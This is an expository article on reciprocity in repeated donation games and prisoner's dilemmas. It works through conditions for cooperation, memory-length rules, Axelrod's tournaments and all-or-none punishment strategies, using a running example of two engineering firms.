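# Reciprocity in repeated interactions: how memory length and limits on response shape cooperation

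## Repeated games and conditional cooperation

Reciprocity in repeated interactions is cooperation that depends on how a partner behaved in earlier meetings. Biologists call it direct reciprocity. Biologists, economists and computer scientists study it through repeated games, which are models in which the same players face the same choice round after round and can base each choice on what came before. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives everyday examples, including executives who trade favours, a journalist who treats a source kindly in the hope of another leak, and US senators who help a colleague and expect help in return. No contract enforces these exchanges. They continue because both sides expect to meet again and have some rule, often unspoken, for what to do when the other fails to deliver.

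Such rules differ in how many past meetings people consider, from one to many, and in whether people answer a slight in full or let most of it pass. These differences matter only if people have a reason to follow a rule at all, and the simplest game provides one.

### A single round

Suppose two small engineering firms in the same town each have one rush week a month, never the same week, and each can lend the other a team to get through it. Lending a team costs the lender €1,000 and is worth €3,000 to the borrower. At the start of each month, each firm decides whether to lend without knowing the other's decision.

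This is the donation game, in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Paying is cooperation (C) and not paying is defection (D). The game is a simple case of the prisoner's dilemma, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes it as the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves. The table below shows the payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1, with firm A's first in each cell.

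| | B lends (C) | B refuses (D) |
|---|---|---|
| A lends (C) | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A refuses (D) | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B lends, A gets 2 by lending and 3 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets −1 by lending and 0 by refusing. Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it refuses, because it avoids the loss of 1 from lending. B is in the same position. So both refuse and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had lent.

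The gain from defecting here is always c, whereas in other prisoner's dilemmas it can depend on the partner's move. The ratio c/b is therefore enough to describe the game, and so it appears in most of the conditions below.

### Adding a next round

Now the firms face the same decision every month, and the probability that another month follows the present one is δ, the continuation probability. It is less than 1 because one of the firms may close or move away, or a competitor may buy it. The arrangement lasts 1/(1 − δ) months on average, which is ten months when δ = 0.9. δ can also represent impatience, because the calculation is the same for a firm that values next month's euro at 90 cents today.

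Suppose firm B is unforgiving. It lends every month until A refuses once, and from then on it never lends again. If A always lends, it collects b − c each month, and the expected total is

(b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

If A refuses today, it collects b once. After that B never lends, and the best A can do is refuse as well and get 0. Lending is at least as good when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which rearranges to δ ≥ c/b.

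Waiting to refuse later doesn't help A either, because A faces the same comparison in every month in which the two are still cooperating. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for δ is 1/3. At δ = 0.2, steady lending is worth 2.5 in total and refusing is worth 3, so A refuses. At δ = 0.9, steady lending is worth 20 and refusing is still worth 3, so A lends.

A threshold of 1/3 is not demanding, because it corresponds to an arrangement that lasts a month and a half on average. The threshold rises quickly as the favour becomes more costly. If lending cost 0.95 for a benefit of 1, the firms would need δ = 0.95, or an expected duration of twenty months.

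No cleverer rule can get below c/b. The worst that B can do to A is to stop lending, and A can always hold its payoff at 0 by refusing too, so permanent refusal is already the harshest punishment in the game. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) accordingly gives the condition as an "if and only if": players who go by their own experience of a partner can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium exactly when δ > c/b. (At equality A is indifferent, and authors differ on whether to count that case.)

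The uncertain ending matters because a known one can undo cooperation. Suppose both firms know that the arrangement stops after twelve months. In the twelfth month there is no future to protect, so both refuse. Each can foresee this in the eleventh month, so both refuse then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Axelrod describes this as the game unraveling. But Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that anecdotes and experiments both suggest people cooperate in long games with a known end. They prove that a small doubt about whether the partner is fully rational can be enough to support this cooperation.

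### What the folk theorem allows

The argument about the two firms is an instance of a much more general result, the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of rules, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Each player has a floor, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. As Fudenberg and Maskin state the theorem, any achievable combination of payoffs that puts every player above their floor can be the average outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, if the players discount the future little enough.

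The proof uses the same device as firm B. Everyone follows the intended arrangement until somebody deviates, and the others then hold the deviator to the floor for ever. However, the punishers may not want to carry out the punishment. An earlier version by the economist James Friedman avoids this problem by having everyone revert to an equilibrium of the single-round game, where each player is already making the best reply to the others. In the donation game the two punishments are the same, because mutual refusal is the single-round equilibrium and also holds each player to the floor.

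For the two firms the floor is 0, and the theorem allows many outcomes besides steady mutual lending. Suppose B lends every month and A only every other month. A then averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5. B's average is low but still above the floor, so if δ is close enough to 1, the threat of permanent refusal will keep both firms to the arrangement. Taking turns, for an average of 1 each, is also an equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1. Never lending is an equilibrium at any δ.

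The folk theorem is a weak guide to behaviour because it permits many outcomes and does not predict which one will occur. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, the only equilibrium is defection in every period when the discount factor δ is below 1/2, but many others appear at exactly 1/2. Patience makes cooperation possible, but which equilibrium the players reach, if any, depends on the rules they actually follow. The classical proof also lets players condition their actions on the whole history of the game, which is hard for agents with short memories.

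### Three simple rules

Three rules come up again and again in this literature.

- Tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, and after that copy the partner's previous move.
- Grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, and then defect for ever.
- Win-stay lose-shift: cooperate in the first round, and after that keep the previous move if the partner cooperated and change it if the partner defected.

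Firm B followed grim trigger in the derivation above. To compare the three rules, suppose firm A follows each in turn against a partner that refuses in the second month and lends in all the others, whatever A does. The last two columns show the total payoffs at b = 3 and c = 1.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner (firm B) | C | D | C | C | C | | |
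| Tit for tat | C | C | D | C | C | 8 | 8 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | 10 | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | D | 10 | 2 |

Under tit for tat, A answers one refusal with one refusal, and the firms finish with equal scores. (If A had lent throughout, it would have finished with 7 and B with 11.) The other two rows are identical, but for different reasons. Under grim trigger, A refuses because B once refused. Under win-stay lose-shift, A refuses in months 4 and 5 because in the month before it had refused while B lent, which gave A 3, a win. If B had also refused in month 3, A would have counted that month as a loss and gone back to lending in month 4, whereas under either of the other rules it would have refused.

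The rules also differ in how much the future must count for cooperation to last. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied agents that learn from their own payoffs in a repeated donation game, where the discount factor plays the role of δ. The threshold is c/b for grim trigger and c/(b − c) for win-stay lose-shift, or 1/3 and 1/2 for the two firms. When both firms follow win-stay lose-shift, a refusal leads to one month of mutual refusal before they resume cooperating. This deterrent is milder, so the future has to count for more. Since δ cannot exceed 1, the benefit must also be at least about twice the cost for the rule to work. This agrees with *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022), where win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium for b ≥ 2c in an infinitely repeated game with rare errors.

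### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes the first, for which fourteen game theorists submitted programs at Axelrod's invitation. Each program played 200 moves against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random, and the highest total score won. On each move, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. These scores make the game a prisoner's dilemma but not a donation game. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry. It won with an average of 504 points a match, compared with 500 for the runner-up and the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation would have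 earned.

Axelrod then circulated the results and asked for new entries. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports the second round, with 62 entrants who could design their programs around the lessons of the first. This time they did not know how long a match would last. The announced chance of ending after any move was 0.00346, which puts δ at about 0.997. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again. Axelrod attributed its success to four qualities: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and its behavior is easy to recognize.

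Axelrod's tournaments don't show that tit for tat is the best strategy, though many readers concluded that it is. A strategy's score in a round-robin depends on the other entrants. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) could measure how much in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, because the Fortran code of the second tournament's entries survives. They ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs and a more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could plausibly have had a different winner. The average cooperation rate was also high, at 75%, since many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit for tat or to cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 later strategies, Borufsen's was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Researchers had trained most of the strategies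 above it with learning algorithms, and the new leaders seem to have gained partly by exploiting weak opponents. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit for tat won none of the 50,000 runs of a 176-strategy tournament.

Tit for tat's success also depended on the scoring. A tit-for-tat player can never finish a match ahead of its partner, because it defects only after the partner has done so. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that tit for tat comes last in the first tournament if entries are ranked by matches won, because it won none. They also used the tournament's scores to replay it in two stages, with three groups of five and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the replays and the original runner-up won 30%. The replay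 is the more telling result because it still counts points, whereas counting wins arguably misses the purpose of a game in which both sides can do well.

Against a tit-for-tat partner, a single refusal saves c now but loses b in the next round, so lending is worthwhile under the usual condition, δ ≥ c/b. When that condition holds, lending is worthwhile in every round, even just after the partner has refused. Geng and colleagues find that a learning agent paired with tit for tat therefore stops retaliating and becomes an unconditional cooperator when the future counts for enough, and a permanent defector when it does not. Because the agent abandons tit for tat in both cases, two tit-for-tat players are an unstable pair in their model.

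### What can vary in a rule

Tit for tat and its two rivals are only three of many possible conditional rules, and they are rather extreme, since each responds to a single refusal by withdrawing all help for at least a month. Conditional rules can vary in four ways, which are easiest to see when help comes in amounts. Suppose that the firms lend by the day, up to ten days a month, and that a firm's cooperation level is the number of days it lends. B has sent ten days every month until now, and this month it sends six.

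How large the lapse looks to A depends first on the memory window, k, the number of recent rounds A considers. With k = 1, A sees six days, a shortfall of four. With k = 4 and a plain average, A sees an average of nine days, a shortfall of one.

Response strength, r, is how much A changes its help for each unit of change in B's. When B falls four days short, A cuts its own help by four days if r = 1 and by two if r = 0.5. The cap, m, is the largest change A will make in response to B. With r = 1 and a cap of three days, A cuts its help by three days this month, and it would cut the same three if B had sent nobody.

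A also needs a baseline for measuring a shortfall, which can be a fixed standard, such as ten days, or B's own record. The choice matters most when B's level of help has changed. If B had been sending two days a month and now sends six, A would cut its help under the fixed standard but increase it if it judged B by B's record.

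## What a memory window contains and how it is used

Two firms can look back over the same number of months and still follow different rules, because they may record different things about each month or use the record differently. Suppose firm A considers the last three months, in which firm B lent, refused, and then lent again. A could respond to that exact order, or only to the fact that B lent twice. A could also consider its own moves in those months, which might explain why B refused.

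### Four ways to use a window

In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) study three types of rule for all-or-nothing cooperation. Each rule lists the player's probability of cooperating in the next round for every record the player can distinguish. The n in the rules' names is the length of the window, so k = n.

- A reactive-n rule has an entry for every sequence of the partner's last n moves.
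- A counting rule has an entry for every number of times the partner may have cooperated in the last n rounds. It is a reactive-n rule that gives all sequences with the same count the same entry.
- A memory-n rule has an entry for every combination of both players' last n moves.

When players can vary how much they cooperate, a player can respond to a moving average of the partner's cooperation levels over the last n rounds. This rule needs one weight per round, which is 1/n in a plain average. It also needs a baseline, a response strength and a cap, and the number of these parameters doesn't change with n.

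| Rule | Depends on | Entries | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive-n | Partner's moves, in order | 2ⁿ | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Counting | Number of partner's cooperative moves | n + 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Memory-n | Both players' moves, in order | 4ⁿ | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Moving average | Partner's average level | n weights | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Tit for tat is a reactive-1 rule with the entries 1 (after the partner cooperates) and 0 (after the partner defects). Win-stay lose-shift needs a memory-1 rule, because the player's response depends on both players' last moves. Tit for two tats, under which a player defects only after the partner defects twice in a row, becomes possible at n = 2. It is a counting rule with the entries 1, 1 and 0 for zero, one and two defections. Tit for tat is not a counting rule at n = 2, because it responds to a defection in the last round but not to one in the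 round before.

If every entry must be 0 or 1, the number of memory-n rules grows from 16 for n = 1 to 65,536 for n = 2 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 3. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* relied on "massive supercomputing" to show that a tiny fraction of these memory-3 rules have the desired properties. Under the same restriction, there are only 256 reactive-3 rules and 16 counting rules with n = 3.

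Counting makes a rule shorter but doesn't reduce what the player has to remember. As Glynatsi and colleagues point out, the player must still know the exact sequence of moves, because the oldest move has to be dropped from the count each round. The same is true of a moving average over n rounds.

### Hard windows and fading memory

All four rules use a hard window, in which a move matters until it is n rounds old and then stops mattering altogether. Memory can also fade gradually. A simple way to model this is for the player to keep one running record and update it each round:

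new record = λ × old record + (1 − λ) × partner's latest level,

where λ is between 0 and 1. A move made j rounds ago then has weight (1 − λ)λʲ⁻¹. The player stores one number and no sequence.

Suppose again that B usually sends ten days of help a month but sends only six in one month. The table shows how far B's record falls below ten days in each later month, first for a plain four-month average and then for a fading record with λ = 0.75.

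| Months after the lapse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fading record | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Both rows add up to four days if the second continues indefinitely. So if A responds in proportion to the shortfall, against a fixed baseline of ten days, it withdraws the same total amount of help in both cases, provided B does not retaliate. With the hard window, A's help jumps back up in the fifth month, although B has done nothing new. With fading memory, A's help recovers gradually, and a trace of the lapse remains (about 0.04 of a day after a year). A rule based on a fading record depends on the whole past, so it is not a memory-n rule for any n, and theorems about finite windows do not directly apply to it.

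### Best replies to a reactive partner

A partner strategy must cooperate fully with itself, and no opponent may be able to gain by refusing mutual cooperation. The first requirement is easy to check for a reactive-n rule, since the entry that follows n cooperative moves must be 1. For the second, Glynatsi and colleagues reduce the set of opponents to check from every possible rule, including those with much longer memories, to a short list. They assume that the game goes on forever and that players care about their average payoff per round, so a loss in a later round counts as much as a loss now.

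Suppose B follows a reactive-n rule, meaning the chance that B lends next month depends only on what A did in the last n months. If B lends with probability 2/3 after any refusal by A, that probability is the same whether or not B lent last time. B's own recent moves therefore don't help A predict what B will do later, so A always has a best reply that depends only on A's own last n moves, which Glynatsi and colleagues call a self-reactive rule.

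An earlier version of the paper, by Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), contains the proofs and a numerical illustration. They matched one reactive-2 rule, at b = 3 and c = 1, with many random opponents. Opponents that used only their own last two moves could reach the same range of payoffs as those that used both players' moves, while those that used only the partner's moves reached a smaller range. A player facing a reactive partner therefore needs to remember only its own moves.

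A does not need to randomise to get its highest average payoff. That payoff is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in any single entry of A's self-reactive rule. As that entry goes from 0 to 1 with the others held fixed, the payoff can therefore only rise, only fall or stay the same, so either 0 or 1 is at least as good as any value between them. This leaves 2^(2ⁿ) rules to test, which is 4 for n = 1, 16 for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3.

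Many of these lead to the same behaviour. A player who follows a fixed rule based only on its own past soon repeats a cycle of moves, and for n = 2 only six cycles are possible. The table shows what A earns per month from each cycle against three different rules for B, with b = 3 and c = 1. In the last column, B lends with probability 1 if A lent in both of the last two months, 5/6 if A refused once, and 2/3 if A refused twice.

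| A's repeated moves | B plays tit for tat | B plays tit for two tats | B lends with probability 1, 5/6 or 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CD | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| CCD | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2 |
| CDD | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2 |
| CCDD | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |

Steady lending earns A 2 a month. Nothing earns more against tit for tat, so tit for tat is a partner strategy. Tit for two tats is not, because A can refuse every second month without provoking a response and earn 2.5 a month. Against the third rule, every cycle earns A exactly 2 a month, so that rule is also a partner strategy. If it were any more generous, some pattern of refusals would earn A more than steady lending.

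### The conditions for one and two rounds

For n = 1, write p_C and p_D for B's chance of lending after A has lent or refused. B's rule is a partner strategy if and only if

p_C = 1 and p_D ≤ 1 − c/b.

If A always refuses, it earns p_D × b a month, which the condition keeps from exceeding b − c. The same condition keeps A from earning more than b − c by alternating between lending and refusing. At b = 3 and c = 1, B may overlook up to two refusals in three. The rule exactly at this limit is generous tit for tat, which is best known as a way to cope with mistakes. Against this rule, A averages b − c a month whatever it does.

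For n = 2 there are four entries. The first letter stands for A's move two months ago and the second for A's move last month. The rule is a partner strategy if and only if

p_CC = 1, (p_CD + p_DC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b) and p_DD ≤ 1 − c/b.

The middle condition comes from the alternating cycle. Every two months, A incurs c once, and B lends with probability p_CD in one month and p_DC in the other. A therefore gains (p_CD + p_DC)b − c on average, which must not exceed the 2(b − c) it would get from steady lending. The last condition comes from permanent refusal. If both conditions hold, no other cycle can be profitable.

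Stability depends only on the average of p_CD and p_DC, so the timing of B's response does not affect it. B could ignore last month's refusal (p_CD = 1) as long as it answered a refusal from the month before strongly enough (p_DC ≤ 1 − c/b). Glynatsi and colleagues likewise show that copying the partner's move from any fixed number of rounds ago, and cooperating until there is such a move to copy, is a partner strategy. Both results depend on players not discounting the future. With discounting, a late response deters less than a prompt one.

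For n = 3 there are six conditions, which can be checked by testing only five deviations: permanent refusal and the repeated cycles CD, CCD, CDD and CCDD. Each deviation limits an average of some of the entries. The conditions become harder to interpret as n grows, and the paper doesn't list them beyond n = 3, although the method still works. In prisoner's dilemmas other than the donation game, there are five inequalities instead of two for n = 2.

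### Counting rules

Counting rules have a simple condition for a window of any length. Suppose the partner has defected d times in the last n rounds. In the donation game, a counting rule is a partner strategy if and only if the player always cooperates when d = 0 and otherwise cooperates with a probability of at most

1 − (d/n)(c/b).

After k defections in the window, the chance of cooperation can thus be at most 1 − kc/(nb). At b/c = 3 and n = 4, this maximum is 11/12 after one defection, 10/12 after two, 9/12 after three and 8/12 after four.

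Suppose B lends with exactly these probabilities and A refuses once. A saves c, or €1,000. For the next four months B's chance of lending is 1/12 lower, which costs A an expected b/12, or €250, each month. The expected loss totals €1,000, so A breaks even. The same holds for any window length n, because a longer window spreads the same total loss, c, over more rounds, at c/n per round.

The condition is necessary because A can repeatedly lend in the first j of every n months and refuse in the rest, so that B's window always contains exactly j months of lending. If r_j is B's chance of lending after such a record, A earns r_j × b − (j/n)c a month, and requiring this to be at most b − c gives the condition. The condition is also sufficient because A's average payoff from any other behaviour is a weighted average of these expressions, with weights equal to how often B's window contains each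 number of lending months. If none of the expressions exceeds b − c, their average can't either. This covers opponents who have longer memories or respond to the order of moves.

If the firms discount the future, the borderline rule no longer deters refusal. At δ = 0.9, the four monthly losses of c/4 are worth only about 0.77c when A decides whether to refuse. B would have to respond more strongly, and the increase needed grows with the length of the window because more of the penalty arrives late.

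### What evolved in the simulations

Players may not adopt a rule even if it can sustain cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore simulated populations of 100 players in which higher-scoring rules tended to spread by imitation. Each population began with unconditional defectors. New rules, whose entries were drawn at random between 0 and 1, appeared one at a time, and each rule either took over or died out before the next appeared. In the standard setting, b was 1 and c was 0.5, and a run lasted 10 million steps for n = 1 and n = 2 and 20 million for n = 3.

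In each of the 20 runs for each type of rule, the rule that resisted the most newcomers met the partner conditions. Players using these rules nearly always cooperated after full cooperation by the other side, and cooperated much less often after defections. Across different costs of cooperation and strengths of selection, cooperation was high only where partner strategies were common.

A longer window clearly raised cooperation when rules could depend on the exact sequence of moves. For counting rules, the gain was much smaller, and was described as negligible in the earlier version of the paper. The same difference appeared when rules could depend on both players' moves. The difference is surprising because, in theory, counting rules can sustain full cooperation at any window length.

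For reactive-2 rules, p_CD and p_DC are interchangeable in the equilibrium conditions, but p_CD usually evolved to be lower in the simulations. Players were therefore more likely to defect after a defection last round than after one two rounds ago, a distinction that counting rules cannot make. The paper attributes the lower p_CD to how new rules arise. They are drawn at random, so p_CC is never exactly 1, only close to it, such as 0.99. Among these imperfect partner strategies, the ones that respond without delay resist newcomers better.

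Drawing new rules at random may also explain part of the benefit of memory. The paper compares the share of all possible rules that are partner strategies with the share that sustain mutual defection. When cooperating requires a small enough sacrifice, partner strategies have the larger share, and their relative share grows with n. With a longer window, a randomly drawn rule is therefore more likely to land near a partner strategy than near a defecting one. If new rules arose as small changes to existing ones, the result might differ. Random drawing cannot be the whole explanation, because the relative share of partner strategies also grows with n among counting rules, which gained much less from memory.

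### Press and Dyson's argument about longer memory

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, argue that a player with a longer memory (Y) has no advantage over a player with a shorter one (X). Their argument has three premises.

1. The same game repeats indefinitely, and each player's score is a long-run average. Scores therefore depend only on how often each pair of moves occurs.
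2. X's rule depends only on the recent history H₀, which both players remember. Y's rule may also depend on an older history H₁, which X has forgotten.
3. Given what each player remembers, the two choose their moves independently in each round.

The second and third premises imply that the probability that X plays x and Y plays y is P(x | H₀) × P(y | H₀, H₁). We can average this probability over all the older histories that came before a given recent history. X's term stays the same because it does not contain H₁, and Y's term becomes P(y | H₀), which is how often Y plays y after that recent history. This average is a short-memory rule. If Y switched to it, every pair of moves would occur as often as before, so by the first premise both scores would stay the same. Y can therefore earn any score against X with a short memory that it can earn with a long one, which is why Press and Dyson say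 that the player with the shortest memory "in effect sets the rules of the game".

Suppose A remembers nothing and lends at random in half of all months, while B plays tit for two tats. B refuses only after A has refused twice in a row, which happens in a quarter of months. At b = 3 and c = 1, A averages 1.75 and B averages 0.75. Both averages would stay the same if B also remembered nothing and lent at random in three months out of four.

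The argument is sound, and the same logic shows that a best reply to a reactive partner needs only one's own moves. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) extends the point to games with discounting, proving that a player whose opponents' rules depend only on the last few rounds always has a best reply that depends only on those rounds too.

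But the equivalent short-memory rule differs for each opponent. If A lent in nine months out of ten, a forgetful B would have to lend in 99% of months to match tit for two tats, and no single memoryless rule can lend in both 75% and 99% of months. Press and Dyson note that a player can work out the equivalent rule only by playing or simulating enough of the game against that particular opponent. In a population, where players meet many opponents, a longer memory can help them tell those opponents apart.

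In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2019) compared memory-1 rules with longer-memory rules that also used the opponent's first two moves. For each pair of randomly chosen memory-1 opponents, they searched for the rule of each type with the best average score. In 152 trials, the longer-memory rule never did worse than the memory-1 rule and often did better. Both faced the same two opponents, so the advantage came from being able to treat those opponents differently.

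Evolution also depends on how well players do against others of their own kind. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014) designed a player that spends the first ten rounds with each opponent working out what rule the opponent follows. It then cooperates with those that seem to use the same method and plays the best reply it can find against everyone else. In simulated populations of 100, where 5% of moves went wrong at random, a single such player was about 44 times as likely as a newcomer with no advantage to take over a population of tit-for-tat players, and about twice as likely to take over a population of win-stay lose-shift players. None of the six rules tested could invade a population of these players. Press and Dyson's setting corresponds to a population of two, in which neither player has another of its own kind to cooperate with.

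*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reports that certain generous memory-1 rules succeed in evolving populations, and uses the memory argument to extend this result to opponents with longer memories. Lee and colleagues reply that the result assumes players cannot identify one another's rules from past play. In their simulations, the information-gathering player was about 16 times as likely as a neutral newcomer to take over a population that used one of these generous rules.

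Press and Dyson also treat X's rule as fixed, but real opponents may adapt. *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma* (2021) studies a memory-1 player and a reactive player who both learn as they play. Against a fixed opponent, the memory-1 player benefits from also knowing its own last move. But when both players learn, the reactive player can end up exploiting the memory-1 player.

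## How much punishment makes cooperation stable

One refusal ends cooperation permanently under grim trigger but suspends it for a single month under win-stay lose-shift. A punishment can also last any number of months in between. It helps to know the shortest one that still deters refusal, because each firm loses b − c in every month of punishment, even when the refusal was an accident.

### The shortest punishment that works

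Suppose that after either firm refuses, neither lends for k months, and then both start again. If A refuses now, it saves c this month and loses b − c in each of the next k months. After that its payoffs are the same as if it had lent. A therefore has no reason to refuse when

c ≤ (b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

Suppose a favour is barely worth its cost, with b = 1.5 and c = 1, and let δ = 0.9. By refusing, A saves 1. Two months of punishment reduce A's payoff by only 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 0.855, so refusing still pays. A third month raises the loss to about 1.22, which is enough to deter A from refusing.

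| Months of punishment (k) | Cost to A at b = 1.5, δ = 0.9 | Smallest δ that works, b = 1.5 | Smallest δ that works, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | none | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Endless | 4.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If the punishment never ends, the sum in brackets is δ/(1 − δ). The condition becomes c(1 − δ) ≤ (b − c)δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b, the threshold for grim trigger. With k = 1, the condition becomes δ ≥ c/(b − c), the threshold for win-stay lose-shift.

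The table also shows that extra months of punishment soon add little. At b = 3, two months deter nearly as well as an endless punishment. At b = 1.5, one month can't deter even a perfectly patient firm, because the firm loses only 0.5 after saving 1. Even with δ = 1, k must be at least c/(b − c) for the punishment to deter.

### A punishment that renews itself

This calculation assumes that the firms stop punishing after k months. They don't stop then under the most obvious rule, which is to refuse if the partner refused in any of the last k months and otherwise to lend. With k = 1, this rule is tit for tat. The table below traces the rule for k = 2 after A refuses once, in month 1, following a long run of mutual lending. The last two rows show a different rule, which the next part explains.

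| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious rule: A | D | C | D | D | D | D |
| Obvious rule: B | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| All-or-none rule: A | D | D | D | C | C | C |
| All-or-none rule: B | C | D | D | C | C | C |

Under the obvious rule, B refuses in month 2 because of A's lapse, while A has nothing against B and lends. In month 3, A refuses because B did so the month before, and B refuses because A's lapse is still in its window. From then on each firm sees a refusal in the previous month and refuses again. Neither firm remembers more than two months, yet the punishment lasts for ever. Lengthening the window doesn't help, because any window of two months or more locks the firms in by month 3. (With k = 1 they take turns refusing instead.)

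The rule is a good deterrent. For k = 2 it even meets the conditions for a partner strategy, so nobody gains by refusing on purpose. But it treats a refusal made in retaliation the same as the refusal that started the quarrel. A would have to break the rule to end the quarrel, by lending in month 3 as well, so that B would see two months without a refusal and lend in month 4.

### All-or-none rules

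A firm that follows an all-or-none rule lends only if both firms made the same choice, to lend or to refuse, in each of the last k months.

In the lower half of the table, A's lapse makes month 1 a mixed month, so both firms refuse in month 2. Month 1 is still in the window in month 3, so both refuse again. By month 4 the window holds only months 2 and 3, which count as unanimous because both firms refused, so both lend.

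The punishment ends after exactly k months because both firms apply the same rule to the same record, so they act alike in every month after a lapse. The lapse remains the only mixed month, and it drops out of the window after k months. Mutual refusal, which prolonged the punishment under the obvious rule, counts towards ending it under this one.

A firm has no reason to cut the punishment short either. If A lends while B is still refusing, A loses c, gets nothing, and creates a new mixed month that restarts the count. When the punishment is over, A faces the same choice as before the lapse. So the inequality for k months of punishment is enough by itself to make the rule a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that it remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those with mistakes.

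Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, coined the name "all-or-none" for rules that look back one round. Win-stay lose-shift is the two-player case. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, extended the idea to rules that look back any number of rounds, k, and to groups of any size. They started from three requirements. Players must keep cooperating after mutual cooperation. A group that shares the rule must return to mutual cooperation after at most k rounds of correction. A player who cooperated while someone else defected must defect for at least the next k rounds. The second requirement sets the maximum length of the punishment, and the third sets the minimum. They prove that any rule meeting all three behaves like the all-or-none rule of length k, except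 possibly after histories that arise only through mistakes.

Their equilibrium condition, for players who don't discount the future, is k ≥ c/(b − c), or equivalently b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k. The required ratio is 2 for k = 1, 1.5 for k = 2 and 1.33 for k = 3. If a partner always refuses, an all-or-none firm lends to it once every k + 1 months. The partner then gets an average of b/(k + 1) a month, which is no more than the b − c it would get from mutual cooperation exactly when the condition holds.

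Hilbe and colleagues also searched all the deterministic memory-2 rules for the repeated donation game, with each player making the wrong move 1% of the time. For benefits of up to ten times the cost, they found eleven rules that were stable and nearly always led to cooperation when both players used them. Four were equivalent to the all-or-none rule with k = 2, four to win-stay lose-shift, and three were versions of win-stay lose-shift that punish a round late. The rules with k = 2 needed a benefit of about 1.53 times the cost to be stable, compared with 2.04 for k = 1, but two players using them cooperated in only 95% of rounds, compared with 97%. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because one of the two players makes a mistake in about one round in fifty, and k = 2 adds one more round of mutual defection each time.

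A player can get the same deterrence with less memory. Hilbe and colleagues compare the all-or-none rule with a generous form of tit for tat that forgives a defection with probability 1/(k + 1). Against a permanent defector, generous tit for tat retaliates for k rounds on average, and it is stable under the same condition on b/c. However, unconditional cooperators do just as well among players who use it, so they can spread and make it easier for defectors to invade. An all-or-none player resists unconditional cooperators by exploiting them. If it defects by mistake against one, it keeps defecting while its partner cooperates, until another mistake occurs. This protects the population against defectors but harms partners who always cooperate.

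### Limited memory and the folk theorem

All-or-none rules support steady mutual lending. By the folk theorem, many other arrangements are also equilibria, though the usual proof assumes that players can remember everything. Limiting memory mostly does not reduce the number of equilibria, although Robert Aumann suggested in 1981 that it might.

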